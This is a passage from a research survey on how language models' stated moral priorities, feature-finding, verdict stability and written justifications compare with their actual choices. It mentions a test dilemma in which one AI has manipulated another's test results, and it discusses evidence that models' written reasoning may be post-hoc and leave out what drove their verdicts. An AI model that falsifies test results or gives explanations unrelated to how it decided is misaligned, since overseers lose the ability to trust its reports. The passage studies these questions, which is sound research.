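Asking a model for its priorities would be much quicker than inferring them from its choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models' stated priorities with their choices in AIRiskDilemmas, a collection of dilemmas for AI systems. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing this would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. If a model chooses to report the deception, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection.

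Researchers used GPT-4o's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices in 3,000 dilemmas to rank 16 values by Elo rating for each model. They also asked the models directly which value in each pair was more important. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, but first in their choices. The correlation between the stated ranking and the ranking from choices was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, on a scale from −1 to 1. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the stated rankings did not help predict the models' choices, but there is no clear evidence that the two rankings tended to be opposite.

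This gap doesn't show that the models misreported their priorities. A question about privacy in general doesn't specify how serious the violation is, while the dilemmas, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, may often have involved serious violations. Someone could rank privacy low in general and still protect it in most of these cases.

The chosen rankings also differed between models of that period. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it 10th and 11th. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher told to assess only technique finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Of these four models, only the two that ranked care highly chose to alert a person. Rankings also varied with context. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned people than when it concerned other AI systems.

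In 2025, Liu, Ghate and colleagues introduced ConflictScope, a system that tests models in conversation (*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, 2026). A researcher chooses the values, and the system generates scenarios in which two of them conflict. In one example, a 74-year-old woman with advanced pancreatic cancer believes that her condition is treatable. Another language model writes the user's message, and the system infers a ranking of the values from the tested model's free-text replies.

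According to a Papernotes summary of the paper, models gave more priority to personal values, such as the user's autonomy, and less to protective values, such as avoiding harm, in conversational replies than in multiple-choice questions. A ranking from multiple-choice tests may therefore be a poor guide to the advice a model gives in conversation. The summary also reports that a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, improved the match with a desired ranking by 14 per cent.

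### Finding reasons and weighing them

A model has to identify Victor's reasons before it can weigh them. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence. Almost all of them used scenarios that already highlighted the relevant facts, and only 48 per cent required a justification of the verdict.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested the two skills separately. Six models from 2024 and 2025 and members of the public listed the relevant features of a case, divided 100 points among them by importance, gave reasons, reached a judgement and named any missing information. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers on each task, and the researchers converted these comparisons into Bradley–Terry scores.

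The first experiment used 12 published scenarios, and the second used 12 new ones with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant details. The scores imply that assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to the public's this often:

| Task | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant features | 53% | 41% |
| Weighing them | 54% | 42% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than the public on both tasks in the second experiment. GPT-4o, which had beaten the public on both in the first, no longer clearly differed from them. The models may have done worse at weighing features because they did worse at finding them. Assessors judged the weights each answer gave to its own list, so even a sensible division of 100 points would look poor if the list left out the most important fact.

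The human answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each scenario. In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Perhaps their training doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps lay assessors don't recognise when it does. Truth-Teller's graders, by contrast, were ethicists.

*MoReBench* (2025) instead scores the reasoning that models write before they answer. For 1,000 scenarios, experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria, such as whether the reasoning considers a particular group of people. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (a critical flaw) to 3 (critically important), and another language model checks whether the reasoning meets it.

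The reasoning of 14 models from 2025 satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 52.7 per cent of those about identifying considerations, and an average of 47.9 per cent of those about integrating considerations and making trade-offs. (The paper's text gives 41.5 per cent for the last of these, but its figures for the individual models average 47.9.) Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest on trade-offs, at 26.9 per cent, and a large Qwen3 model scored highest, at 65.1 per cent.

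These marks are better than they look, because even answers that experts wrote to be of high quality averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 overall, where 1 is a perfect score. Longer reasoning also meets more criteria, which may explain why small models often beat larger ones from the same developer.

### Rewording, reordering and irrelevant detail

A model that weighs reasons well should give the same verdict when only the wording changes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether models do this, using 2,939 personal conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The four main models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were already old by 2026.

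| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as adding an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |

When the models judged the same text three times, they contradicted themselves in about 8 per cent of cases, and small edits to the text changed their verdicts no more often than that. Retelling the story changed them far more often. The forum's verdicts can blame either side, both or neither, and the models' verdicts changed most often where they had blamed both or neither.

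Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question is asked matters most, but the last two rows come from only 100 stories, which they chose so that four kinds of verdict would be equally common. Unstable verdicts make up a much larger share of this sample than of the full collection, so those two percentages are too high to compare directly with the others.

Changing a single sentence could also change the verdict in a close case. One man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine gave her severe anxiety. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. The new sentence doesn't change what he did, though a person might also find him less sympathetic after reading it.

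Newer models' verdicts seem less affected by wording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10 pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording. Every model gave the same verdict for both versions in at least 9 pairs. With only 10 pairs, though, the true rate could be well below 90 per cent.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models to follow a single moral theory and found contradictions in up to 78 per cent of comparisons. But their questions varied the moral conflict slightly as well as the style, so some of the different answers may have been appropriate.

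### Do the stated reasons drive the verdict?

Models now arguably weigh reasons competently. GPT-5.2's choices usually fitted a ranking, recent models mostly kept their verdicts when the wording changed, and assessors preferred GPT-4o's weighing of published cases to the public's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts changed most in ambiguous cases, which people also find hard. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of the options.

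The sceptical reading is that models have learned what moral arguments look like and write one to suit a verdict they reached some other way. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls reasoning post-hoc when the model has settled on its answer before writing any reasoning. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models gave fluent explanations that left out what had influenced their answers.

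Kasat and colleagues also compared the justifications and choices of 13 models in six classic dilemmas. The two were mostly consistent, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often appealed to universal principles while making choices more typical of simple rule-following. Such a mismatch suggests that the justification may not reflect how the model chose. A match is much weaker evidence that it does, because the model could have written the justification to suit its verdict.

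Madur's study gives the sceptic some support. Switching reasoning on changed the verdict in 1 to 9 per cent of 100 scenarios, depending on the model, and changed the moral theory given as its basis in 9 to 19 per cent. The stated theory was therefore less stable than the verdict. But several theories often support the same verdict, so a change of theory does not show that the reason was invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also used only 33 tokens of reasoning on average, roughly a sentence or two, so its results barely test the effect of reasoning.

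Asking models to explain first changed 22.8 per cent of their verdicts, but merely moving the instructions changed almost as many, so we can't attribute the changes to the explanations. If models settle on their verdicts in advance, as the sceptic holds, explaining first should make no difference. The experiment doesn't show that the sceptic is wrong, because the explanations may have had no effect.

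Changing one thing at a time gives stronger evidence. Suppose that, in a version of the case where the two sides are nearly balanced, a model advises Victor to tell his client about his inexperience and gives her right to know as the decisive reason.

| Change | If her right to know drives the verdict | If the explanation is post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| The client has said she doesn't want to hear about his experience | The model moves towards silence | The model still advises telling and finds another reason |
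| The researcher replaces the model's reasoning with an argument for silence | The model moves towards silence | The verdict stays the same |
| The researcher swaps the order of the two options | The verdict stays the same | The verdict may change, though the explanation never mentions order |

The first change tests whether the fact affects the verdict, and the second tests whether the written reasoning does. If a model responded correctly to the first but ignored the second, it would be weighing the client's right to know, but not in the text it shows the user. Its advice might be good, but its explanations could mislead anyone who used them to check that advice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes similar evidence from other reasoning tasks, where models may give the same answer after researchers remove their reasoning or replace it with incorrect reasoning.

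These tests only work on close cases. If five good reasons favour telling, removing one shouldn't change the verdict, whatever role the explanation plays. In Madur's study, the five models disagreed about 21 of the 100 scenarios. On those 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed when they answered without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with reasoning. This suggests written reasoning affects verdicts in close cases, but the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study.
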